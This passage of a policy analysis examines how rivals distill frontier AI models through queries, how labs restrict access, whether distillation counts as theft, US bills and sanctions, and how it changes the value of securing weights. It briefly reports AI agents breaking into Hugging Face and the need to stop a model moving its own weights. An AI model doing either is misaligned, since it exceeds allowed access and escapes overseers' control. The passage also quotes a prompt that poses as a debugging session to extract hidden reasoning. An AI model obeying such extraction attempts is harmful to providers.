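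Visible changes have drawbacks too. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log and not in the answer, so people testing Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. A visible switch also lets a real distiller see which requests the filter catches.

That last drawback is the agencies' whole case for secrecy. The case is a good one where the provider has strong evidence, such as payment details shared across hundreds of accounts, because banning those accounts achieves little when new ones replace them within hours, and secret restrictions would affect few honest customers. The case is much weaker for accounts that merely look suspicious, where most of the people affected may be innocent. A provider could tell those customers that it has restricted their accounts and let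 them appeal. Distillers would learn something from the notice, but they would also lose the full model, and the provider could still truthfully say that every other customer gets what they paid for.

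## Controlling who may query the strongest models

Defences that change a model's answers don't restrict who can query it. An owner can also control who gets an account, which model the account can use, and what that model will do for its user. These controls treat query access as something to secure, much like the weights.

### Forms of restricted access

Leading developers already restrict access in several ways and often combine them.

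| Form | Example | What a distiller still gets |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Models a lab keeps for its own research or for writing training data | Whatever passes into the public models that learned from them |
| Selected organisations first | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from 3 September 2026 | Everything on general sale, once that begins |
| One model with different safeguards | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | General ability, and part of what the safeguards block |
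| Some functions only for testers | GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions | Nearly everything except those functions |
| Identity checks | Anthropic's stricter verification, announced in February 2026 | Everything, through bought or borrowed identities |
| Regional bans | American companies' limits on where customers may be | Everything, through resellers abroad |

Keeping a model in-house is the most complete way to stop outsiders from querying it, and leaves theft as the only direct way to get it. But if the lab trains its public model on the private model's answers, a rival can still gain some of the private model's abilities by querying the public one.

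Outside distillers cannot query a model while its launch is limited to selected organisations, but this stage can be short. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said paying ChatGPT subscribers would get the model within days. Alibaba's campaign against Claude lasted 45 days, so a delay of only days would hardly disrupt a similar campaign.

Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit Astra's most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers. Keeping the group small permanently is a much stronger limit because the testers receive so little text. If 50 testers each received 100,000 tokens of replies a day (invented figures), they would need about five and a half years to collect ten billion tokens, the size of a large reasoning data set. But a single dishonest or hacked tester could collect ten million, the size of the Alpaca set, in 100 days. That is too little to copy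 a broad range of abilities but might be enough to teach a narrow one.

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model sold with different safeguards, so a distiller who queries Fable learns from the same general reasoning and programming ability that Mythos has. Fable's safeguards filter out only certain subjects, and Kaunismaa and colleagues' chemistry experiments show that a distiller can still gain some ability in filtered subjects. This arrangement protects dangerous abilities better than commercially valuable ones.

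Identity checks work by making accounts more expensive. If a distiller wants $E$ exchanges, each account makes $q$ of them before the provider bans it, and each account costs $c$ to open, then the accounts cost

$$\frac{E}{q}\,c$$

If each fraudulent account cost 200 dollars, the 24,000 that Anthropic reported in February would cost 4.8 million dollars. If a stricter check raised the price to 1,000 dollars and better detection halved the exchanges each account made, the same campaign would need twice as many accounts and cost 48 million dollars. Both prices per account are invented. The higher total, about a third of MiniMax's yearly spending on research computing, would be a significant expense for a company like MiniMax but not for a government. The effects of identity checks and per-account limits multiply, so a provider gains most from using both. Resellers weaken the effect because their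 ordinary customers help pay for the accounts.

Regional bans have the same weakness. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the accused Chinese companies use not only resellers but also aggregators, which pass requests on to many models and automatically obscure who sent them. When a provider blocks one path, the companies' software switches to another. The companies also spread their queries over several providers, so no single provider sees the whole campaign.

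### Other people's conversations

Distillers can get a model's outputs without an account by buying other users' conversations. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), developers can buy chat logs from third-party services that run on Western models. Identity checks and regional bans don't prevent this because the people in those conversations are legitimate users.

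A hypothetical service with 100,000 daily users who each make ten exchanges would log a million exchanges a day. In about a month, it would log about as many exchanges as the 28.8 million that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

Logs are worse training material than answers a distiller has requested, because the buyer can't choose the questions, ask the same one eight times and keep the best answer, or try to get the model to reveal its hidden reasoning. Many conversations will be trivial. But the logs of a coding service would be full of real programming tasks carried out with tools, which is what several of the accused companies wanted.

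A provider could forbid services built on its model from selling their logs, and could audit the larger services. Access control would then cover customers' records as well as their identities, and records are much harder for a provider to see. Restricting a model to a few testers also helps, because there are few conversations to sell.

### Signs that the restrictions slow a distiller

The first reported sign that limits on distillation hurt the labs that rely on it, as Kratsios had predicted, came in late November. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report in The Business Times, says that Z.AI missed the planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model designed with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A person familiar with the matter attributed this partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. The report says these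 safeguards also slowed Moonshot, which denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture.

Since 19 November, a new American chip rule has required operators of certain overseas data centres to have a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. The rule came too late to explain much of the delay to GLM-5.5, which was due that month, though Reuters' source thinks it could push the release into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Lin (2026) in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, expects limits on distillation to affect mainly the updates between major releases, which depend on post-training, and limits on computing to have a major impact on the pre-training of flagship models. GLM-5.5 is a flagship, so if Chan is right, safeguards against distillation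 are unlikely to be the main cause of its delay.

The evidence on Z.AI comes from one unnamed person, and a lab that is behind schedule may prefer to blame someone else's safeguards. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected distillation, more than four times the number in its February and June disclosures combined. Better detection could explain some of the increase, but the restrictions then in force had not stopped very large-scale collection.

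### Whether distillation is theft

A customer who breaks a provider's terms may be in breach of contract. Harsher penalties depend on whether the conduct is also theft or a computer crime. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids it without permission, according to a Reuters article in The Straits Times. The article also says that distillation is not illegal.

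Sokhansanj argued in July 2026 that distillation fits none of the three kinds of intellectual property law that might make it theft.

- Copyright could cover a model's software, but distillation doesn't copy the software. The answers have no human author, so copyright protects them only where a person contributed enough. Making them the lab's property would let it control the later use of text it did not write.
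- A patent covers an invention, and distillation doesn't by itself use a patented method. The frontier labs haven't claimed that it does.
- Trade-secret law protects information whose owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, whereas anyone with an account can get ordinary answers.

The labs' best argument comes from trade-secret law. A distiller with thousands of accounts can learn more about a model than any one customer could. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court allowed a trade-secret claim over the mass copying of insurance quotes that anyone could look up one at a time. Sokhansanj thinks that case doesn't apply to distillation, because it involved a proprietary database and alleged copying of software code.

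Sokhansanj accepts that the case would be different if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning or token probabilities, but in July he saw no evidence that they had. Later disclosures describe attempts to extract hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware quotes a prompt from Anthropic's September report that told Claude it was in a debugging session and asked it to repeat its earlier reasoning exactly. Lin reports that OpenAI says it disrupted an effort to extract protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Neither account establishes that a distiller got complete traces. If one did, the trade-secret claim would be stronger under Sokhansanj's test.

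He considers the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American statute against hacking, more promising. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a person breaks this law by entering parts of a system that are closed to them, but not by using the open parts for a bad reason. A customer who signs up honestly and then trains a model on the answers therefore probably doesn't break it.

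A banned customer who returns under a false name or through a proxy may count as bypassing an access control under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who entered others' credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. By this reasoning, identity checks could help a provider in court even when they fail to keep distillers out. A provider that requires proof of identity can show a court the barrier and the lie used to get past it, whereas one that accepts any email address gives a distiller little to bypass. The statute would be hard to use against someone who only bought logs, since the buyer never accessed the provider's computers.

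Officials and many of their allies prefer to describe model extraction as theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that covert, industrial-scale distillation can "cross the line into IP theft". The House Select Committee on China called in a report for the Commerce Department to treat model extraction as industrial espionage and for the Justice Department to consider prosecutions, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese*. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asked Congress in 2025 to make it a crime to intentionally distill a model in breach of its terms.

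An article in Just Security makes a stronger case for punishment by relying on national security instead of property law, though its author thinks a CFAA charge may fit better than a trade-secret one. Abilities taken from American models could reach the Chinese military, which has signed dozens of contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The government can put a company on the Entity List without proving theft, as long as it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company threatens American security or foreign policy.

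This also answers the charge that American labs are hypocritical because they trained on other people's writing without permission. Just Security argues that copyright owners can sue those labs in American courts, and that the security interest remains regardless of what the labs did. That is a fair defense of sanctions, but it doesn't justify giving the labs new property rights in their models' answers, which is Sokhansanj's main worry.

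### The American measures

On 23 April 2026, the White House set out its position in NSTM-4, a memorandum from Kratsios. In it, as quoted by Asia Times, he accused foreign entities, principally in China, of "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" and of using jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026), the government would promote information sharing among American developers, help them detect extraction, and explore ways to hold offenders accountable. IAPS, a think tank, asks for specific accountability mechanisms and for policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips in its policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

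A presidential memorandum in June directed the defence secretary and the head of the NSA, among others, to work with companies on security protocols that would keep advanced models from "being stolen, copied or compromised", in the words of Government Executive (2026). Distillation was one of the concerns, which fits the argument that a model's capabilities can be copied through queries as well as by stealing its weights.

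The main proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, introduced on 15 April. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model, where the querying does any of the following:

1. gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits
2. uses fraudulent or unauthorised credentials
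3. breaks terms that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, timing and pattern, from coordination between accounts, and from overlap with another model's development. The State Department would have 180 days to identify the attackers and would publish a list of them. The President could then block their property in the United States. A committee of agencies would also have to vote on adding companies to the Entity List, but only for attacks after the first assessment. The campaigns of 2024 to 2026 would therefore not trigger a vote, though the President could still block the attackers' property.

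The bill's definition is both too wide and too narrow. Any foreign person who breaks the provider's terms becomes an "entity of concern", wherever they live, so a Canadian student who fine-tuned a small model on Claude's answers without permission would qualify. The bill wouldn't cover American companies such as xAI, which Musk admits has distilled OpenAI's models. It may also not cover people who buy conversation logs, because the definition depends on how someone queried the model, and the users in those conversations queried it legitimately.

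The bill also gives model weights as an example of what these attacks acquire. Published query attacks have recovered only a small part of any production model's weights, so the bill will do little to protect weights.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43 to 0 on 22 April, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), so the definitions may have changed. The Congressional Budget Office (2026), in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, estimated that the bill would cost 35 million dollars through 2031. Neither chamber appears to have passed it by early December. Congressional leaders had by then agreed to put three bills on chips into the annual defence package, but Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* doesn't name the distillation bill among them. If the bill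 hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will have to start again under the Democratic majorities elected in November.

A milder bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, followed on 22 October. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for stopping them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The bill went to a House committee.

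The executive branch doesn't need a new law to impose sanctions, and Bessent said in his July post that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table". According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), an interagency panel had already approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

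The US government later acted against accused companies on other grounds. In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek's products out of federal civilian systems as a supply-chain risk (Steptoe, *Sanctions Update*, 2026). In November the Commerce Department put a Singapore unit of Alibaba on the Entity List because it feared chip diversion (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). Alibaba denies diverting any chips. No company appears to have been penalised for distillation itself.

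Sanctions would also have gaps. Just Security notes that listed Chinese companies have set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks, and that the US government had suspended until November 2026 a rule extending restrictions to companies owned by listed ones. Beijing could retaliate by limiting exports of rare earths, and the United States has little buffer against a shortage. The author therefore wants penalties to rise in stages, with clear conditions for lifting them.

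### Objections to closing access

The most immediate cost of restricting access is lost revenue. A lab pays for training by selling subscriptions and API access, and a model earns most while few others can match it. Each month of restriction costs the owner roughly a month of general sales and delays a rival that depends on distilling the model by roughly a month. If another lab sells a comparable model openly, the owner loses customers and the distillers query the other lab's model. Restrictions would work better if the leading labs adopted them together, but competitors who agree to withhold products risk antitrust trouble. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have cooperated only by sharing information about distillers. Sokhansanj suggests a targeted antitrust exemption for that kind of cooperation.

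Researchers would bear some of the burden too. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮* (何映辰, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes worries that the House bill relies too heavily on terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change at any time. It relays proposals to limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, to publish a summary of the evidence against everyone on the attackers list, and to protect open-source development and safety research explicitly. These changes would remove most of the danger to the Canadian student without weakening enforcement much, since Anthropic's accusations all involve large numbers of accounts.

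The effect on open models is harder to repair. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* notes that Western developers may legally train on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models but not on those of GPT or Claude. Thinking Machines, for example, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its Inkling model. Qwen's share of new adaptations of open models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. If Moonshot learned from American models, some of those models' capabilities are reaching American developers through China.

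Sequoia, a venture capital firm whose start-ups would benefit from cheap models, proposes that frontier labs sell training rights to verified Western companies. The labs could offer older models or particular abilities, meter and audit the use, and exclude the most sensitive biological and cyber abilities. Licensing would also help with detection, because large-scale collection without a licence would look more suspicious once honest distillers had one. But it would create more copies of the models' answers, and a licensed company could leak its data set or publish a model that anyone can distill.

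Sokhansanj's broadest objection is that ability and wealth would concentrate in a few companies if frontier labs could stop everyone else from learning from their models. The labs themselves learned from published research, open-source software and the writing of millions of people, and they still learn from their users. Vetting would add to their power, because they would choose who may use the strongest tools. The concern is much weaker for a narrow set of dangerous functions, such as writing working exploits, than for general reasoning and programming, where a ban on training on model outputs mostly protects the labs' business.

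Lambert doubts that providers can close off access that distillers spread over so many accounts. The record so far largely supports him, as does the existence of resellers and a trade in logs. Closing access completely may not be necessary, though. Getting data three months late, paying ten times as much for it or missing the best model would set a commercial rival back considerably. These obstacles matter much less to someone who wants one dangerous ability, because a small data set may be enough and a single leak can supply it. Broad account restrictions are therefore most useful against competitors, while access to dangerous functions needs to be limited to a group small enough for the owner to know each user.

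## What distillation implies for weight security at capability thresholds

Google and OpenAI promise to guard a model's weights more strictly once the model passes a capability threshold, but they write these promises as if stealing the weights were the only way to obtain its capabilities. If distillation made weight security pointless, developers could relax these promises for any model they sell to the public. The protection lost would depend on who is allowed to query the model and what other models can already do.

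### What the developers promise

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) pairs each of its thresholds with a security level on RAND's scale. Google adds its own level, SL2+, which is SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

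| Developer | Threshold | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with low to medium resources | SL2+ |
| Google | Significant help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ |
| Google | Manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour, with severe harm | SL2+ |
| Google | AI development substantially faster than its historical rate | SL3 |
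| Google | Automation of any team of Google's AI researchers at a similar cost | SL4 |
| OpenAI | High, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon | Layered defences, strict limits on access, constant monitoring and outside audits |
| OpenAI | Critical, such as attacking many well-protected systems without human help | No further development until OpenAI has specified the controls |

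OpenAI is revising its framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI does not appear to have released a revised framework since, so the published one still has no security standard for the level GPT-6 Astra has reached.

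Anthropic calls its own promises of this kind "if-then" commitments. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the ASL-3 security standard aimed to stop non-state attackers (AGORA, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*). In May 2025, the company excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from that standard. In February 2026, it rewrote the whole policy around published safety goals and regular risk reports, according to its version log (Anthropic, 2026). The log runs to version 3.3, from May 2026, and lists no changes concerning distillation. Version 3.4 took effect in July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

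Google's security measures cover theft and unauthorised changes to the weights. OpenAI asks its security staff to map the ways an attacker could gain access to a model or misuse it. That is broad enough to include distillation, but OpenAI's framework only mentions distillation in reference to its own smaller models. Some of OpenAI's safeguards against misuse would also hinder distillers. For example, it suggests identity checks to stop banned users from opening new accounts at scale, and testing how many accounts a hired attacker can open undetected. But neither company's thresholds require it to estimate how much of a dangerous ability someone could distill.

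This omission weakens Google's reasoning about weapons. Google chose SL2+ because the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be capable of stealing it. But distilling a model takes accounts rather than a team of hackers. A stronger group could also distill the model and publish the result for anyone to download, as Moonshot does with its weights. So the skill needed to steal a model is a poor guide to who will end up with its capabilities.

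Distillation can also loosen the requirements. Google may lower a security level if public models with weaker security have similar abilities. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without them. It must also judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Under these terms, an open-weight model distilled from GPT-6 Astra could justify weaker protection for Astra. That would be reasonable only if the copy matched Astra in the dangerous ability. Kimi K3 shows that a model can come close in general ability but remain far behind in hacking.

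### The weakest-door argument

Nevo's remark that security is a weakest-link game has a simple consequence if it holds here. A model's protection is only as good as its most open channel, so an owner who sells answers gains nothing by locking up the weights. Whether this is true depends on what the attacker wants. Write $T$ for the cost of stealing the weights and $D_j$ for the cost of distilling a particular ability $j$. An attacker who can use either route pays

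$$c_j=\min(T,\,D_j)$$

for that ability. $T$ is the same for every ability, because a thief takes the whole model. $D_j$ varies, and it is very high for an ability that the provider's filters mostly block.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that stealing a model's weights costs $100 million, distilling its general programming skill costs $10 million, and distilling its hacking skill despite its filters costs $500 million. The owner then improves security until theft costs $1 billion. A rival that wants the programming skill still pays $10 million, so the improvement does nothing to stop it. But an attacker that wants the hacking skill must now pay $500 million instead of $100 million. The weakest-door argument therefore holds for each ability separately but not for the model as a whole, because the cheapest route can differ between abilities.

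It also assumes that every attacker can use every method. An intelligence service with no interest in training models would still rather steal one, and a company without hackers can only query the model. Distillers also have to wait until the owner sells access, whereas a thief can take the weights as soon as training ends.

The argument is much stronger for companies than for channels, since a thief who takes a comparable model from another lab gets much the same thing. Suppose three labs have equally good models. Two of them each have a 4 percent chance of losing their weights within six months, and the third has a 50 percent chance. The chance that at least one lab loses its weights is $1-0.96\times0.96\times0.5$, or 54 percent. Perfect security at the two careful labs would lower it only to 50 percent, while bringing the third lab up to their standard would lower it to 12 percent. Google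 says its recommended security levels will be effective only if the entire field applies them.

### How many months theft takes away

UK AISI puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the leaders on cyber tasks, which gives a rough way to measure what security protects. If every rival trails by that much in everything, and none got that close through theft, then rivals would match a new model $L$ months after its release anyway, where $L$ is the lag. A thief who takes the model $t$ months after its release therefore gains $L-t$ months.

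| When the thief takes the weights | Months gained if rivals trail by four | Months gained if rivals trail by seven |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | 7 | 10 |
| On release day | 4 | 7 |
| Two months after release | 2 | 5 |
| Six months after release | 0 | 1 |

Stealing a model's weights on release day saves an attacker the full time needed to distill it, but that advantage is almost gone six months later. Weight security matters most before release, when distillers have nothing to query.

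An owner doesn't know when a theft will happen, so the average matters more. If a thief succeeds at a constant rate of $h$ a month, the average time until someone else has an equal model, by theft or by catching up, is

$$M=\frac{1-e^{-hL}}{h}$$

The table gives the average number of months that each of two labs stays ahead. The first has an even chance of losing its weights within six months. The second meets an informal standard for protection against states, under which a top-priority state operation should have an 80 to 90 percent chance of failing over two years. At 85 percent, $h$ is about 0.0068.

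| Rivals would catch up in | Even chance of theft within six months | 85 percent chance of no theft in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 12 months | 6.5 | 11.5 |

If rivals without hackers lag by six months, the stronger security adds about a month and a half, and if they lag by twelve, it adds five months. Anything that slows these rivals, including successful limits on distillation, therefore makes weight security more valuable, so the two protections are complements. The calculation leaves out the time a thief needs to get the model running and the fact that rivals trail by different amounts in different abilities.

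### Four kinds of model

Weight security becomes less valuable as more people can get the same capabilities elsewhere, so knowing which capability threshold a model has reached isn't enough to decide how much to spend on securing its weights.

Nobody outside OpenAI can query GPT-6.1 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it is holding such models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Distillers can reach GPT-6.1 Astra only indirectly, through any public model that learned from it. Weight security protects OpenAI's entire lead in this case, and that lead may be longer than for a public model because rivals can't study the product. OpenAI also has to keep the model from moving its own weights, and Google lists preventing this among the purposes of its security measures. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI cut its research clusters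 off from the internet to contain the models it trains. This should also make it harder for a thief to get the weights out.

Developers' rules cover unreleased models to different degrees. OpenAI requires its High security controls while a model is in development, and it assesses major agents that only its own staff use. Google says it manages risk throughout development but schedules its full assessment of dangerous abilities before a model's first external release. A model that Google never released might miss that assessment, although Google can use its research progress to judge whether a model has passed the thresholds for AI research. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors examine a company's internal use of models and its protection against theft, since a model can cause harm without ever reaching customers. The proposal would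 matter most for models like GPT-6.1 Astra, about which outsiders otherwise know only what the owner chooses to publish.

For a model that the owner offers only to vetted users, weight security is worth nearly as much, but the users become the easier target. Suppose 50 organisations have access and each has an independent 2 percent chance per year of an intruder getting into its account. The chance of at least one break-in per year is $1-0.98^{50}$, or 64 percent. The owner could meet the two-year standard for its weights and still be likely to lose some of the model's answers. But the intruder gets only as much text as the account's limits allow, and the owner can close the account but can't recall stolen weights. A security requirement for such a model should therefore cover the users' accounts as well as the weights. Strong authentication and a low quota for each user would cost little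 compared with SL4.

Anyone who is good at distillation can get general reasoning and programming ability from a public model with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5.1. Weight security therefore does little to keep these abilities from a capable lab after the first few months. It still protects much of what the filters hold back, but only as well as the filters work. If a developer spends heavily on SL4 but little on its filters, a customer may be able to get the model's full hacking skill with a clever prompt, without stealing the weights.

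Weight security matters least for a model that open-weight models already match. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest open models take so much computing and expertise to run and fine-tune that mainly well-resourced groups pose a danger. A thief would need the same resources to use stolen weights, so stealing a comparable model would give such a group little that it couldn't download. Z.AI, one of the companies the American agencies accuse of distillation, co-wrote this framework and publishes its own models' weights.

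Even then, a developer would save little by relaxing security for one old model. The old weights usually sit in the same data centres as the new ones, behind the same controls, and a thief could use them to look for prompts that also defeat the newer model's safeguards. The match also has to include the ability that triggered the threshold. Anthropic's report that GLM-5.3 has hacking skills like those of Claude Mythos Preview would, if correct, weaken the case for guarding Mythos as a hacking tool, but it would not show whether the two models have similar knowledge of biology.

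### Models that speed up AI research

Very strong security is most justified for models that can do AI research. Google recommends SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI development because a thief could use it to build stronger models. It recommends SL4 for a model that automates a research team's work. With such a model, a thief with enough computing power could quickly get far beyond the other thresholds. Google accepts that SL4 may slow its own innovation considerably. It recommends only SL2+ at the weapons and cyber thresholds, and for cyber its stated reason is that stronger security would hold back innovation.

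Acceleration makes each month of lead worth more. Anthropic's threshold for AI research, as it clarified in April, is a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities. Suppose that a lab's progress doubles in speed once it reaches this threshold and that its nearest rival is six months behind. By the time the rival reaches the threshold, the leader has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace, so the same six-month lead is now twice as large in capability. A thief who stole the model on the day the lab reached the threshold, and had enough chips, would close the whole gap and start accelerating when the lab did.

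Distillation is a poor substitute for stealing the weights of a model that does research for its lab. The lab can keep all of the model's answers in-house. If it sells access, customers can collect examples of good research code, but the experiments the model runs for the lab depend on the lab's own data, tools and earlier results. Little of this would appear in the answers customers could use to train a student model.

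The two-year standard suits these models because an attacker who fails to steal one can try for its successor on the same network. The standard is demanding, because if a state makes four independent attempts in two years, each must have a 96 percent chance of failing for there to be an 85 percent chance that all four fail. It also goes beyond Google's recommendation, since only SL5 is meant to withstand a state's top-priority operations. If OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3, as Reuters' sources said, they would have to improve by at least two levels. RAND warned in 2024 that sufficient security would require AI companies to start investing immediately, and to invest well beyond what they seemed likely to.

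One objection is that nobody can protect a file in daily use against a state's top-priority operation for two years, and that labs will refuse to work on an isolated network. This objection is strong for a model that serves millions of customers but weaker for one that a few hundred researchers use inside the lab, because isolation is much less disruptive when nobody outside needs the model's answers. Partial success would also be worth something, since a 50% chance of holding out for two years is much better than a 50% chance of holding out for six months.

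Google has a different reason for going no higher than SL3 for models that accelerate research. It expects the acceleration to come from systems of models built into a lab's workflows, so the weights alone would give a thief less of it. This is plausible while people still run much of the research, but less so as models take over the workflow, because a stolen model could then rebuild the missing tools itself.

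### Spending the money elsewhere

Critics of strong weight security can accept most of this and still prefer to spend the money on restricting access or on preparing for a time when everyone has the capability.

In the months-of-lead calculation, if rivals would catch up in six months and there is an even chance of theft within that time, the owner stays ahead for 4.3 months on average. Raising security to the two-year standard brings this to 5.9 months. Access controls would do as much without any improvement in security if they kept rivals from catching up for ten months, but it is doubtful that limits on queries could add those four months. Nobody knows how much the present lag would lengthen without distillation, and the reported delay to GLM-5.5 is weak evidence. A lab can improve its security on its own, but lengthening the lag depends on what every other lab sells.

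Security also slows research. A 13 percent slowdown would set a lab back about a month and a half over a year, roughly as much time as the stronger security gained it in the six-month example. For a company in a close race, that would cancel the commercial benefit. A slower pace is less of a drawback for safety, and OpenAI now says that its safety requirements slow its releases.

Preparing for diffusion means using whatever lead exists to make society harder to harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a temporary "defender's window", in which cyber defenders should get advanced AI and fix weaknesses before offensive tools become widely available. OpenAI sells the AI it wants defenders to use, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A four-month lead is worth little if nobody fixes weaknesses in that time. Tse and colleagues likewise count society's resilience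 as one of four factors that determine how large a safety margin an open-weight model needs.

Weight security gives defenders time to prepare, and how much time they need depends on the threat. Software companies can distribute a fix for a security flaw within days, so a short lead may be enough for much of cybersecurity. Google recommends SL2+ for cyber for this reason, expecting automated defence and social adaptation to limit the harm from a stolen model. Defences against biological weapons, such as vaccines, stockpiles and better ventilation, take years to prepare, and Google warns that the difficulty of defending against some of these weapons could make a leak of the weights highly damaging. It still recommends SL2+ for them, on the grounds that the most likely users couldn't steal the model. But someone else could steal or distill it and publish the result, so biological weapons seem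 a better reason than cyberattacks to pay for a higher security level.
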